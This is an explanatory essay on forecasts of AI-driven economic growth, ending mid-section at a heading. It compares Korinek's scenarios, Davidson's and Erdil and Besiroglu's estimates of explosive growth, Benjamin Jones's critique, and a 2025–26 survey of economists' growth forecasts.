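Economic history supports the view that there is no upper limit to the complexity of tasks people can do. Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have taken over simple tasks and workers have moved to harder ones. The argument for a limit is that the brain is a computing device of finite size, which takes in information through slow senses and passes it on through slow language. Korinek noted in 2023 that the largest AI models were already close to the brain on many measures of computational complexity.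 Korinek (2024) reports in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that the computing power behind the leading models grew fourfold a year and algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient, for a combined tenfold gain each year.

The argument that human tasks have a maximum complexity seems right in principle, because the brain is finite. It is weaker as a forecast, because AI that uses as much computation as a brain may still lack many of the brain's abilities. Business as usual could also last for decades even if there is a maximum, as long as it is far away.

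### Output and wages

In the business-as-usual scenario, output keeps growing as it has in recent decades. In the two AGI scenarios it grows much faster, because a shortage of workers no longer holds it back. Wages rise at first in all three scenarios, but in the AGI scenarios they then collapse as the economy gets close to AGI.

Korinek and Suh explain wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Automation lowers wages by leaving workers fewer tasks, while new machines and buildings raise them by making workers more productive in the tasks they still do. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough for capital to keep pace, but if it is fast, they can fall long before machines can do everything. Automating research could raise the returns to labour as well as capital, but a shortage of a resource in fixed supply, such as land, could make the fall in wages worse.

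Korinek's 2024 paper gives a simple reason for the collapse. Once machines can do any job, output becomes

Y = A × F(K, L + M)

where A is technology, K is ordinary capital, L is human workers and M is machines that do the same work. F describes how capital and labour combine. Since L and M are simply added together, a worker can't earn more than it costs to have a machine do the job, and that cost falls as machines multiply. Labour had the opposite position in the industrial age. It was the scarce input, and its average return rose about 20-fold.

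The same process that lowers wages also makes society much richer, so Korinek thinks governments could compensate workers out of the gains. He says the economy might change more slowly than AI does because of regulation, slow-moving organisations, chip shortages, and a wish to keep human judges, priests and lawmakers. AGI could arrive on schedule while growth stays ordinary for some years, so the probability of ordinary growth over a given period may be higher than that of the business-as-usual scenario.

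### What "more than 10 percent" allows

Each scenario has a probability above 10 percent. If the three cover every possibility, business as usual has between 10 and 80 percent, because the other two together have more than 20. The two AGI scenarios together have between 20 and 90 percent.

Expected growth varies widely across that range. If growth averages 2 percent a year under business as usual and 10 percent in either AGI scenario, expected growth is 3.6 percent when business as usual has an 80 percent probability and 9.2 percent when it has a 10 percent probability.

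The three scenarios also leave out some possibilities, such as AGI in 50 years or a long stagnation. Any probability given to those leaves less than 100 percent for the three, but business as usual still has between 10 and 80 percent, and the AGI scenarios together still have more than 20 percent.

The 10 percent minimum suits Korinek's purpose. He wanted governments to test their policies against each scenario and to have teams of experts update the probabilities as new data arrive on AI benchmarks, investment, adoption and productivity. A finance ministry needs only to believe that a collapse in wages is plausible to test whether its tax system would survive one, but it needs a more precise probability to decide how much to spend on preparing.

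Korinek kept the same 10 percent minimum for at least ten months. His slides *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), made for the Joint Vienna Institute, which trains public officials, again list scenarios that he considers more than 10 percent likely, starting with business as usual. His paper from the month before assumes that AGI will arrive in the foreseeable future, but he did this to keep the analysis clear, so it doesn't show that he had become more confident.

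### The Anthropic Institute scenarios

The 2026 scenarios come from a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. Korinek and colleagues, including the growth economist Charles Jones, look only as far as 2030. They base their scenarios on numerical assumptions about what AI can do and how people use it, and the scenarios don't mention AGI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
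|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
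| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% today) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment rate (3.8% normally) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's work that people do with AI or hand over to it, which is 4, 12 or 30 percent. The estimate for mid-2026 is 1.4 percent, based on records of how workers use Anthropic's Claude models combined with US Census Bureau surveys of firms. This share would have to triple in three and a half years to reach the modest scenario, and grow about 21-fold to reach the extreme one.

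Each assumption in the extreme scenario differs from its counterpart in the modest scenario by a factor of three or less. AI can help with 2.5 times as many tasks, people use it for three times as much of that work, and the gain per task is 2.7 times as large (measured in logarithms, as in the model). Multiplied together, these factors make the effect about 20 times as large, which matches the difference in GDP gains between the two scenarios. Two people could therefore expect very different economies even if they disagreed only moderately about each assumption.

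In the modest scenario, AI gives the economy about ten extra months of ordinary growth by 2030. In the substantial scenario, growth exceeds the 4.7 percent the United States reached in 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by 40 percent between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, or about 10 percent a year on average, with the fastest growth at the end.

Only the first scenario is modest growth, since 5.4 percent is more than two percentage points above the usual rate. No scenario falls between 2.4 and 5.4 percent, although many forecasts do, including the median of 3.3 percent that economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave for rapid AI progress.

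Growth could exceed the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, and their model can't produce an explosion driven by AI research. In every scenario, faster discovery adds less than 1 percent to productivity by 2030. The scenarios also leave out financial crises, weak demand and catastrophes, any of which could slow growth.

In the extreme scenario, the result also depends heavily on how easily the economy can add computers, buildings and other capital, which nobody has measured well. Depending on the value assumed, GDP ends up 21 to 43 percent higher than without AI.

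In the extreme scenario, average wages are almost 10 percent higher than without AI, although wages for cognitive work are 11.5 percent lower. In the model, AI can do only cognitive work, so builders, nurses' aides and drivers become relatively scarce, and their wages end up about a third higher. In the 2023 AGI scenarios, by contrast, average wages collapse.

### What the American public expects

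Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs. They didn't ask about growth, but used the model to turn each person's answers into an economic forecast.

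The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030. Just over half of adults expected it to run a small online business without employees by then, and 39 percent expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery. Another 40 percent thought it would never make such a discovery. The typical respondent expected people to use AI for only 40 percent of the work it could do, and to save a third of the time when they did.

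The model turns these answers into a median GDP gain of 8.6 percent by 2030 and growth of 5.3 percent a year, very close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the forecasts runs from 3 to 10 percent growth. A quarter of respondents gave answers that imply growth of 10 percent or more, but each of them might hold that view with little confidence, so this doesn't mean there is a 25 percent chance of such growth.

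These forecasts cover only the 3,259 people who answered all five questions, and those who were unsure about any of them may well have expected something different. Many respondents would probably have given a much lower growth figure if asked for one directly, because few people know that their views on AI and time savings imply faster growth than at the height of the dot-com boom.

### The case for and against giving no probabilities

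Korinek and colleagues write that their scenarios are not predictions, and they don't assign them probabilities. This helps people who disagree about growth find out which assumption they disagree on, and surveys can later show who was right about it. Nobody learns much if someone gives the extreme scenario a 10 percent chance and it doesn't happen, but if someone predicts that people will use AI for 60 percent of the work it can do, surveys of firms will show well before 2030 whether that is on track. Early evidence is useful because almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027, so economists can't yet use GDP figures to tell which one is happening.

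The paper doesn't give probabilities for its scenarios, so readers have to supply their own to calculate an expected outcome, and the result depends heavily on which they choose. Someone who gives the modest, substantial and extreme scenarios probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent would expect AI to raise GDP by 4.1 percent on average, while someone who gives them 40, 40 and 20 percent would expect 10.4 percent. Even for the first person, the extreme scenario adds more to the average than the modest one does, despite being 16 times less likely.

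Readers will assign their own probabilities to the three scenarios anyway, and the side-by-side columns may lead them to treat the middle one as the likeliest, especially when the public's answers fall there. Korinek and colleagues say that none of the three can be ruled out, but this would be true even if one had a probability of 98 percent and the others 1 percent each. Korinek's 2023 statement excluded such lopsided probabilities.

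The paper also calls it prudent to prepare for disruption. That advice makes sense only if the larger scenarios are reasonably likely or if preparing takes few resources. A rough minimum probability, like the one from 2023, would have been enough to support the advice without false precision.

### Davidson's estimate of 30 percent

In the conclusion of his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson is confident that the probability of explosive growth this century is more than 10 percent. In an appendix, he gives his best guess of about 30 percent, along with probabilities for slower growth.

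| Growth of world output per person | Probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% a year for more than ten years, starting before 2100 | about 30% |
| Above 5% a year for more than 20 years, but never explosive | about 8% |
| Between 1.5% and 5% a year, as in recent decades | about 25% |
| Below 1.5% a year | about 40% |

The figures add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding. Davidson puts about 65 percent on growth no faster than today's, and most of that on a slowdown, though he is often cited as a believer in explosive growth. Ideas are getting harder to find, and if the population grows more slowly, so will the number of people looking for them.

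He builds the 30 percent from three judgements:

1. There is a 45 percent chance that AI will be able to do any job a top worker could do remotely by 2080. He chose 2080 to leave two decades for growth to speed up.
2. If so, there is an 80 percent chance that AI would tend to cause explosive growth. He bases this mostly on his trust in models where growth comes from new ideas.
3. There is a 75 percent chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it.

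Multiplying the last two probabilities, 0.8 × 0.75, gives a 60 percent chance of explosive growth if such AI arrives in time. Multiplying that by the 45 percent chance that it does arrive in time gives 27 percent. The possibility that something other than advanced AI causes explosive growth adds another percentage point.

Davidson writes that on a different day his 30 percent estimate might be as low as 15 percent or as high as 60. If he had guessed the conditional probability directly, he would have said 75 percent rather than 60. Erdil and Besiroglu later cited the 30 percent as conditional on advanced AI, but it already accounts for the chance that such AI doesn't arrive.

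The 45 percent estimate is the most outdated part of Davidson's forecast. It combined a colleague's forecast based on computing power, surveys of AI researchers and a historical comparison, all from before ChatGPT. Someone who now puts that probability at 90 percent but otherwise agrees with Davidson would put the chance of explosive growth at 54 percent. Better AI alone can't raise that chance above 60 percent, because the remaining uncertainty is about economics.

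Extrapolating from history alone would give higher odds. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, which gave a median date of 2043 for the first year of explosive growth. Davidson thought this was too early, partly because recent growth has been much slower than the curve implies. For his own projection, he measured how the growth rate had changed each time the economy grew by 60 percent. He then drew future changes at random from that record, giving more weight to recent ones. His median date was 2093, with a 15 percent chance that explosive growth never comes.

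Neither projection accounts for the fact that richer societies no longer have more children, which Davidson thinks is why growth stopped accelerating. His 30 percent estimate therefore depends on AI playing the role that population growth once did. The evidence against explosive growth that he found most persuasive was a 2018 survey that asked experts about growth up to 2100, but not about AI. None of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that growth would average above 6 percent a year.

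Davidson and Korinek have since worked together on the 2026 model in which automated software research leads to infinite output within six years. That model is relevant to the second judgement, how strongly advanced AI would tend to cause explosive growth, but not to when such AI will arrive.

### Benjamin Jones's review

Open Philanthropy asked several economists to review the report. One of them, Benjamin Jones, said in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* that he thought growth of 30 percent by 2100 was very unlikely, but he preferred not to give a probability.

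Jones objected to the argument that growth has risen tenfold before and could do so again. The size of the past increase depends on the starting point. Growth has risen tenfold if it was once 0.3 percent, a hundredfold if it was once 0.03 percent, and by an infinite ratio if it was once zero. History clearly shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to wrongly dismiss growth of 3 percent. Jones's point weakens the historical argument, but Davidson is right that a lack of precedent doesn't make a growth rate impossible.

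Jones was mainly concerned about bottlenecks. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, yet farming has shrunk from about half of the economy to a few percent because food became so cheap. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone across town faster. And if testing an AI physicist's theory requires a bigger particle collider, people have to build one first.

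Jones and Davidson each calculated how much richer people would be if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones's answer was 50 percent richer, and Davidson's was four times as rich. The gap comes entirely from how easily they assume one task can replace another. In the weak-links formula, Davidson's answer requires an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds, and Jones's implies about 0.37. If AI took over that half of the economy within five years, Jones's figure would add about 8 percent a year to output and Davidson's about 32 percent. Whether the result is a boom or an explosion therefore depends on a parameter that economists can't measure well.

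Davidson also suggested that world output could rise a hundredfold without much new infrastructure if advanced AI let everyone consume as much as people who now spend a million dollars a year. Jones answered that most countries already fail to use decades-old technologies, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights. He saw no argument that AI would solve those problems. He also expected doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions in rich countries to resist its use.

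By the end, Jones and Davidson were closer than their opening positions suggest. Jones said a century of 30 percent growth would make people 250 billion times richer, which he found close to absurd. He thought a burst of about a decade was more plausible. Davidson's 30 percent covers any burst that lasts more than ten years. Jones may still consider that unlikely, but much of his criticism was about growth lasting far longer than Davidson's definition requires.

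### Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu give higher odds than Davidson. They put even odds on widespread automation and explosive growth both happening by 2100. If AI can do nearly all work, they consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not", which they define as 33 to 66 percent. They argue for this conditional estimate at length but leave the case for the unconditional one to other work.

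If the probability of both AGI and explosive growth this century is 50 percent, and the probability of explosive growth given AGI is at most 66 percent, the probability of AGI must be at least 76 percent. That is far above Davidson's 45 percent for a similar kind of AI by 2080. The estimates of explosive growth given AGI hardly differ, since Davidson's 60 percent lies within Erdil and Besiroglu's range.

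They go through the objections and judge how likely each one is to prevent explosive growth. "Unlikely" means 10 to 33 percent, and "very unlikely" means 1 to 10 percent. They apply these labels to eight objections besides regulation.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | unlikely |
| Some tasks take very long to automate | unlikely |
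| AI isn't reliable enough to use widely | unlikely |
| Official statistics miss the growth | unlikely |
| Research turns out harder than expected | very unlikely |
| People prefer human-made goods and services | very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | very unlikely |
| Physics sets a limit | very unlikely |

For shortages, they start with the historical record, in which growth rates have risen about 30-fold since the first farming societies and one major bottleneck, slower population growth, has appeared. From this record, a simple statistical rule gives a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth rises tenfold again. They then lower the figure after looking at actual resources. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy that people use, and cities cover less than 2 percent of habitable land. Even if output needed energy and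 land in fixed proportions, it could grow nearly a hundredfold, which would take about 17 years at 30 percent a year.

Their answer on human-made goods is similar. Suppose people insisted on human workers for a quarter of all tasks, and other tasks were poor substitutes for those. If nobody changed jobs, unlimited AI in the remaining three-quarters would only double output. But displaced workers could move into the human-only tasks, which would make output eight times as large. If that happened within eight years, growth would average 30 percent a year. The argument depends on a former accountant quickly becoming a good therapist or teacher, which is optimistic.

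Objections that are each unlikely to prevent explosive growth can still be likely to prevent it together. If each "unlikely" objection has a 20 percent chance of preventing it, each "very unlikely" one has a 5 percent chance, and all are independent, the chance that none of the eight succeeds is one in three. Regulation, the objection Erdil and Besiroglu take most seriously, would lower it further. They avoid this conclusion by arguing that the objections are connected. If AI turns out to be extremely good at solving problems, it will find ways around many bottlenecks at once, and if it is disappointing, several objections will probably hold at once. This is reasonable and raises the chance that all the objections fail, but it also makes their estimate a judgement rather than a calculation.

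They consider any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low, given AI that can do most or all tasks. That seems too strict, because someone who uses Jones's lower elasticity and expects automation to take decades could get below 20 percent without an obvious mistake. Their warning against confidence in the other direction is easier to accept, because every estimate applies growth models far outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

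Growth below 30 percent a year could still be much faster than normal. In an example from Erdil and Besiroglu, slow automation prevents explosive growth by spreading a 10,000-fold increase in output over 80 years. Output would still grow about 12 percent a year, doubling every six years.

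## What economists forecast in the 2025–26 survey by Karger and colleagues

Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists how likely fast AI progress is and how much growth it would bring. By comparison, Davidson's 30 percent is one person's estimate, and Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds come from two people. The median economist expects the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in both the late 2020s and the late 2040s. If AI progress is rapid, the median rises only to 3.3 percent in the first period and 3.5 percent in the second. Because the economists answered both questions, one can work out whether they forecast modest growth more because they doubt that AI will advance quickly or because they doubt that fast progress would change growth much.

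### Who answered

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from American think tanks and research institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Of the economists, 43 study growth and technological change and 24 study AI. The other two come from a pool of well-known economists that included every Nobel laureate in economics.

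The questionnaire took eight hours on average. The researchers paid experts $100 an hour and superforecasters $60 an hour, for five to ten hours, and gave members of the public $30 or $40 each. They also offered prizes of up to $500 for the strongest written reasoning rather than for accuracy, which nobody can judge before 2030.

Economists with long careers and economists in North America were less likely to take part, so the researchers gave their answers more weight. The most heavily weighted economist counted 13 times as much as the least. The researchers did not reweight the other groups.

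### What AI can do in each scenario

The table gives examples of what AI can do at the end of 2030 in each scenario.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs labs with human assistants and improves existing technology | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | Does about half of those that take a person eight hours | Does almost all that take up to five days | Matches or beats every human freelancer |
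| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Prize-winning novels, with the film script and the contracts |
| Office work | Errands of up to an hour | Projects lasting several days | Running a film studio as well as a competent chief executive |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do it in any American home, as fast as most people | Do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

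Even the slow scenario involves a good deal of progress. In August 2025, shortly before the survey began, the longest software tasks that AI could complete at least half the time took professionals a little over two hours, according to the evaluator METR.

The rapid scenario is hard to meet because it requires advances in both office work and robotics. Someone who was sure that AI would outperform every programmer by 2030, but doubted that robots would be fixing pipes, could reasonably choose the moderate scenario. The researchers told respondents to expect uneven progress and pick the best overall match. In their written answers, those who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Respondents therefore probably gave the rapid scenario a lower probability than they would have given to AI that surpasses people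 only in office work.

### The scenario weights

| Average weight | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The average economist gave a 61 percent probability to AI progress being either moderate or rapid. People who work on AI gave rapid progress a probability only two percentage points higher than economists did, although some heads of AI companies predict upheaval within a few years.

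Individual economists disagreed much more than the groups did. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. The median was 10 percent, below the average of 14, because some economists gave much higher probabilities. The middle half of the answers ranged from 16.8 to 60 percent for slow progress, with a median of 38.3, and from 31.5 to 64.5 percent for moderate progress, with a median of 50.

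The researchers also showed respondents an earlier result, which may have influenced their answers. In June 2025, a panel of 361 experts had expected 22.3 percent of future experts to choose the rapid scenario as the best match, 47.9 percent the moderate one and 29.8 percent the slow one. The economists gave moderate progress almost the same figure, 47.4 percent, but they were estimating the probability that each scenario would get the most votes, whereas the panel was predicting vote shares. A political party can expect 22 percent of the vote and have almost no chance of winning, so the economists' 14 percent for rapid progress is not necessarily more sceptical than the panel's 22.3 percent.

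Economists' views may also have been changing. In February 2026, a separate group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a shorter version of the survey. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent probability, twice that in the main survey, though the two samples also differ in other ways. The panel's unconditional growth forecast for the late 2020s was still 2.5 percent.

### Growth and productivity

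The economists' median forecasts for annual GDP growth are below. The ranges in brackets run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th, so the typical economist sees a one-in-ten chance of growth below the range and the same chance of growth above it.

| | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Moderate progress | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Rapid progress | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.5) | 3.5% (1.0 to 7.0) |
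| Unconditional | 2.5% (1.0 to 4.0) | 2.5% (0.4 to 5.0) |

These ranges describe one typical economist's uncertainty. A pooled distribution, which averages everyone's probabilities, has longer tails.

The economists' growth forecast of 2.5 percent is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts for 2025–2029 that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight, including forecasts by the Congressional Budget Office, the Federal Reserve and the International Monetary Fund, are between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. The White House's Office of Management and Budget forecasts 2.8 percent. Two of the nine forecasts extend to the late 2040s, with growth of 1.3 and 1.6 percent.

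Most of the official forecasts are about the same as the economists' forecast for slow AI progress. Judging by that comparison, the possibility of faster progress adds about half a percentage point to the typical economist's forecast of annual growth. That forecast, 2.5 percent, is close to the recent growth rate of 2.4 percent, but many forecasters expect growth to slow as the population ages, and the economists expect AI to make up for the slowdown.

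The other groups gave similar unconditional forecasts for the 2020s and higher ones for rapid progress.

| Median annual growth | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid | 2045–2049, unconditional | 2045–2049, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

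The AI experts' 5.3 percent and the public's 4.5 percent are more than two points above the recent rate, so they fall outside modest growth. The economists' 3.5 percent is within it but would be unusual. The United States last had ten years of growth above that rate in 1992–2001, as Karger and colleagues note in a summary of the survey. From 1951 to 1973, growth averaged 4.06 percent, when the population was growing faster. If growth moved steadily between the economists' two forecasts for rapid progress, the economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050. On the unconditional forecasts it would reach $43.7 trillion, a difference about as large as all the growth since 2016.

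TFP forecasts follow the same pattern. TFP has recently grown by about 1 percent a year. The median economist expects 1.2 percent in the late 2020s and 1.5 percent in the late 2040s, compared with CBO forecasts of 0.8 and 1.1 percent. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects 2.0 and 2.5 percent.

Economists in the survey forecast that TFP growth in the late 2020s will be one percentage point higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. That difference is 14 times Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points and in the middle of the 0.8 to 1.3 points that Aghion and Bunel estimated from past technological revolutions. The economists seem to expect AI that outperforms people at most tasks to raise productivity growth about as much as electricity or computers did. Their GDP growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 1.3 points, close to the 1.4 that the textbook model implies.

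### Why the average comes out at 2.5 percent

Multiplying the economists' average weights by their median forecasts for 2025–2029 reproduces the unconditional median:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

Suppose that economists kept the same weights but expected rapid progress to bring growth of 15 percent a year, the threshold that several sources use for explosive growth. The average would then be

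0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 15% ≈ 4.1%

The table varies the weight on rapid progress and the growth assumed under it. It splits the remaining weight between slow and moderate progress in their original proportions. The 5.5 percent column uses the typical economist's 90th percentile.

| Weight on rapid progress | Growth of 3.3% if rapid | Growth of 5.5% if rapid | Growth of 15% if rapid |
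|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 15% |

The economists' growth forecast is modest mainly because they expect little extra growth even from very capable AI. An economist who was certain of rapid progress, but otherwise agreed with the median, would forecast growth of only 3.3 percent. Someone who gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance but expected it to bring growth of 15 percent would have a higher average forecast, 4.1 percent. The low probability they give rapid progress also matters, but it makes a large difference only for people who expect such progress to transform the economy. News of faster AI progress should therefore barely change the typical economist's growth forecast, which fits the February panel's answers.

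Economists consider the moderate scenario the most likely. In it, AI could replace nearly all of a company's customer-service staff and do almost any freelance programming job that takes up to a week. Economists expect growth to be 0.6 percentage points higher in this scenario than under slow progress.

The weighted average is only approximate because it combines median forecasts using average weights. This could mislead if the economists who consider rapid progress likely also expected much more growth from it, but they did not. For 2025–2029, those who gave rapid progress more than the median weight expected it to bring 3.3 percent growth, and the rest expected 3.5 percent. For the late 2040s, the weighted average is 2.6 percent, close to the reported 2.5 percent.

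Without the conditional forecasts, the unconditional median would be weak evidence against explosive growth. For example, an economist who sees a 14 percent chance of 15 percent growth, and otherwise expects about 2.3 percent with the usual uncertainty, would still have a median forecast of about 2.6 percent.

### The economists' reasons

To explain why they expected so little extra growth, economists most often said that new technology spreads slowly and unevenly. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity noticeably. One wrote that the typical manufacturer needed 50 years to switch to electricity. Firms have to reorganise, retrain people and satisfy regulators before they can benefit from a new tool.

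The economists expect AI use to spread slowly. Generative AI assisted with about 3 percent of working hours in 2024, and the median economist expects this share to reach 8 percent by 2030 with slow AI progress and 24 percent with rapid progress. Labour productivity would grow by 2.0 percent a year with slow progress and 3.2 percent with rapid progress, a difference that would make workers about 6 percent more productive after five years. For the additional assisted hours to account for this difference, AI would have to make each one roughly 37 percent more productive. That is close to the 35 percent gain in the modest scenario of Korinek and colleagues, and rather low for AI that can run a film studio. If AI also did much work entirely by itself, which involves no assisted hours, the gain per assisted hour would have to be even lower.

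Many economists also expected other forces to hold growth down: an ageing population, less immigration, trade wars, political instability and climate change. These are good reasons to expect less than 3 percent growth without AI, but they can't explain much of the gap between 3.5 and 15 percent. In the textbook model with α at 0.7, for example, growth is only 0.7 percentage points lower with a workforce that shrinks by 1 percent a year than with a stable one.

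Shortages of energy, chips and data centres were a third common reason. Power plants and factories take years to build, even if AI improves quickly. But the economists didn't expect shortages to stop AI from expanding. Assuming rapid AI progress, their median forecast was that AI would use 7.4 percent of American electricity in 2030 and 15 percent in 2050, up from about 1 percent in 2024.

Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. Davidson answered a similar argument in his exchange with Benjamin Jones. Others mentioned war, social unrest or the loss of control over AI, any of which could make growth much lower than the median forecast under rapid AI progress.

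The respondents with the highest unconditional forecasts mostly expected AI to speed up science. One economist, who forecast 4 percent growth by 2030, thought AI would add about two percentage points and outweigh the effects of demographic decline and political conflict. This reasoning resembles the argument from models in which AI does research, but with a smaller effect on growth.

Slow adoption is a convincing reason to expect ordinary growth before 2030, but less so for the late 2040s. If AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect it to assist with 62 percent of working hours by then, yet they forecast growth of only 3.5 percent. To justify that forecast, they must assume either lasting bottlenecks, like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model, or a boom that has already ended. Some expected the boom to have ended by then. One wrote that AI's effect on the level of output would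 mostly have occurred within 25 years, as the effects of earlier technologies did.

### Weaknesses of the sample and the questions

The researchers contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 of them (3 percent) completed the survey. Removing people who didn't meet the criteria left 121. Superforecasters, whom the researchers already knew from earlier projects, completed it at a much higher rate, with 38 of 54 finishing.

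The economists who answered also differ from the pool the researchers drew on.

| | Economists in the sample | Economists in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Based in Europe | 60% | 41% |
| Based in North America | 35% | 55% |
| Under 45 | 59% | 36% |
| More than 20 years of experience | 26% | 57% |
| At least one article in a top-five journal | 37% | 56% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 10% | 26% |
| Well-known economists | 3% | 11% |

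The researchers corrected for experience and region but not for citations, journal articles or fame. The correction left the unconditional forecasts at 2.5 percent. It lowered the forecasts that assume rapid progress from 3.5 to 3.3 percent in the late 2020s and from 4.0 to 3.5 percent in the late 2040s, so experienced and North American economists seem to expect less from AI. Economists with more citations might expect less still, but the sample included only two well-known economists, too few to establish what the most prominent economists think. People willing to spend eight hours on questions about AI may also be unusually interested in it, which weighting by age or region can't correct.

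These problems could move the medians by a few tenths of a point, perhaps a whole point, but are unlikely to hide a majority that expects explosive growth. The 95 percent confidence interval for the economists' unconditional median is 2.0 to 2.8 percent for the late 2020s. With rapid progress, the interval is 3.0 to 3.9 percent for the late 2020s and 3.0 to 4.0 percent for the late 2040s.

The way the researchers asked about growth is a bigger worry. Respondents saw a chart of past GDP growth next to the question, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have stayed too close to it. The median answer was 2.5 percent, which also appeared in the instructions, where annualised growth was explained with an example of GDP rising by 2.5 percent in one year and 2.9 percent in the next. The survey also asked for annual rates directly, which Moll and Imas advise against. But AI experts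 saw the same chart and still forecast 5.3 percent for the late 2040s under rapid progress, so the chart didn't prevent higher forecasts.

Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), a post on an economics blog, predicts that the survey will remain the best available set of estimates for some time. That seems fair for economists' views on the periods the survey covers, but the choice of periods leaves out a lot.

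The first growth forecast covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, so the most capable systems in the rapid scenario could arrive after that period ends. A forecast of 3.3 percent average growth also looks more modest than it is, because the period began in 2025, before most of the AI progress. If growth is 2.3 percent in each of the first three years, it has to reach 4.8 percent in each of the last two to average 3.3 percent.

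The second forecast covers only 2045–2049, and the survey didn't ask about the 15 years in between. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year from 2032 to 2042, it would end that decade twice as large as with 2.5 percent growth. If growth then fell back to 3.5 percent, an economist who foresaw all of this would have given the same answer for the late 2040s as the median economist in the survey.

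## How much probability goes to very fast growth, and why forecasters disagree

Economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave a probability of about 1 percent to growth above 10 percent a year in the late 2040s, and 5 percent if AI progresses rapidly. Both figures depend on how the researchers combined the answers and on their assumptions about the extremes. Some people at AI companies expect such growth within a decade. Researchers disagree about whether the two groups differ over AI or over economics.

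### Two ways to combine forecasts

Respondents gave a median, a 10th percentile and a 90th percentile for their unconditional and rapid-progress forecasts. Karger and colleagues got their main results by taking the median of each across respondents. For example, the combined 90th percentile for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress is 7.0 percent because half of the economists put their 90th percentile below that and half above. The researchers also built a pooled distribution by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves.

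Pooling forecasters' probability distributions preserves the views of a minority that expects something extreme, unlike taking the median of their 90th percentiles. Suppose nine forecasters are sure growth will stay below 5 percent, while a tenth sees a 50 percent chance that it will exceed 10 percent. The median of their 90th percentiles is below 5 percent, and it would be the same if the tenth forecaster agreed with the others. The pooled distribution gives growth above 10 percent a probability of 5 percent, because the tenth forecaster's 50 percent counts for a tenth of the total.

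In the survey, pooling raises the top of the economists' range for the late 2020s under rapid progress from 5.5 to 6.4 percent and leaves the bottom at 1.2 percent. For the late 2040s, it raises the 90th percentile from 7.0 to 8.43 percent.

A pooled distribution shows how much probability a group gives to an outcome, but it isn't necessarily the best forecast. Karger and colleagues prefer medians for their main results because each person's percentiles are noisy, and they cite evidence that medians may be more accurate. Pooling well-calibrated forecasts can also produce a badly calibrated one.

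### The probability of growth above 10 percent

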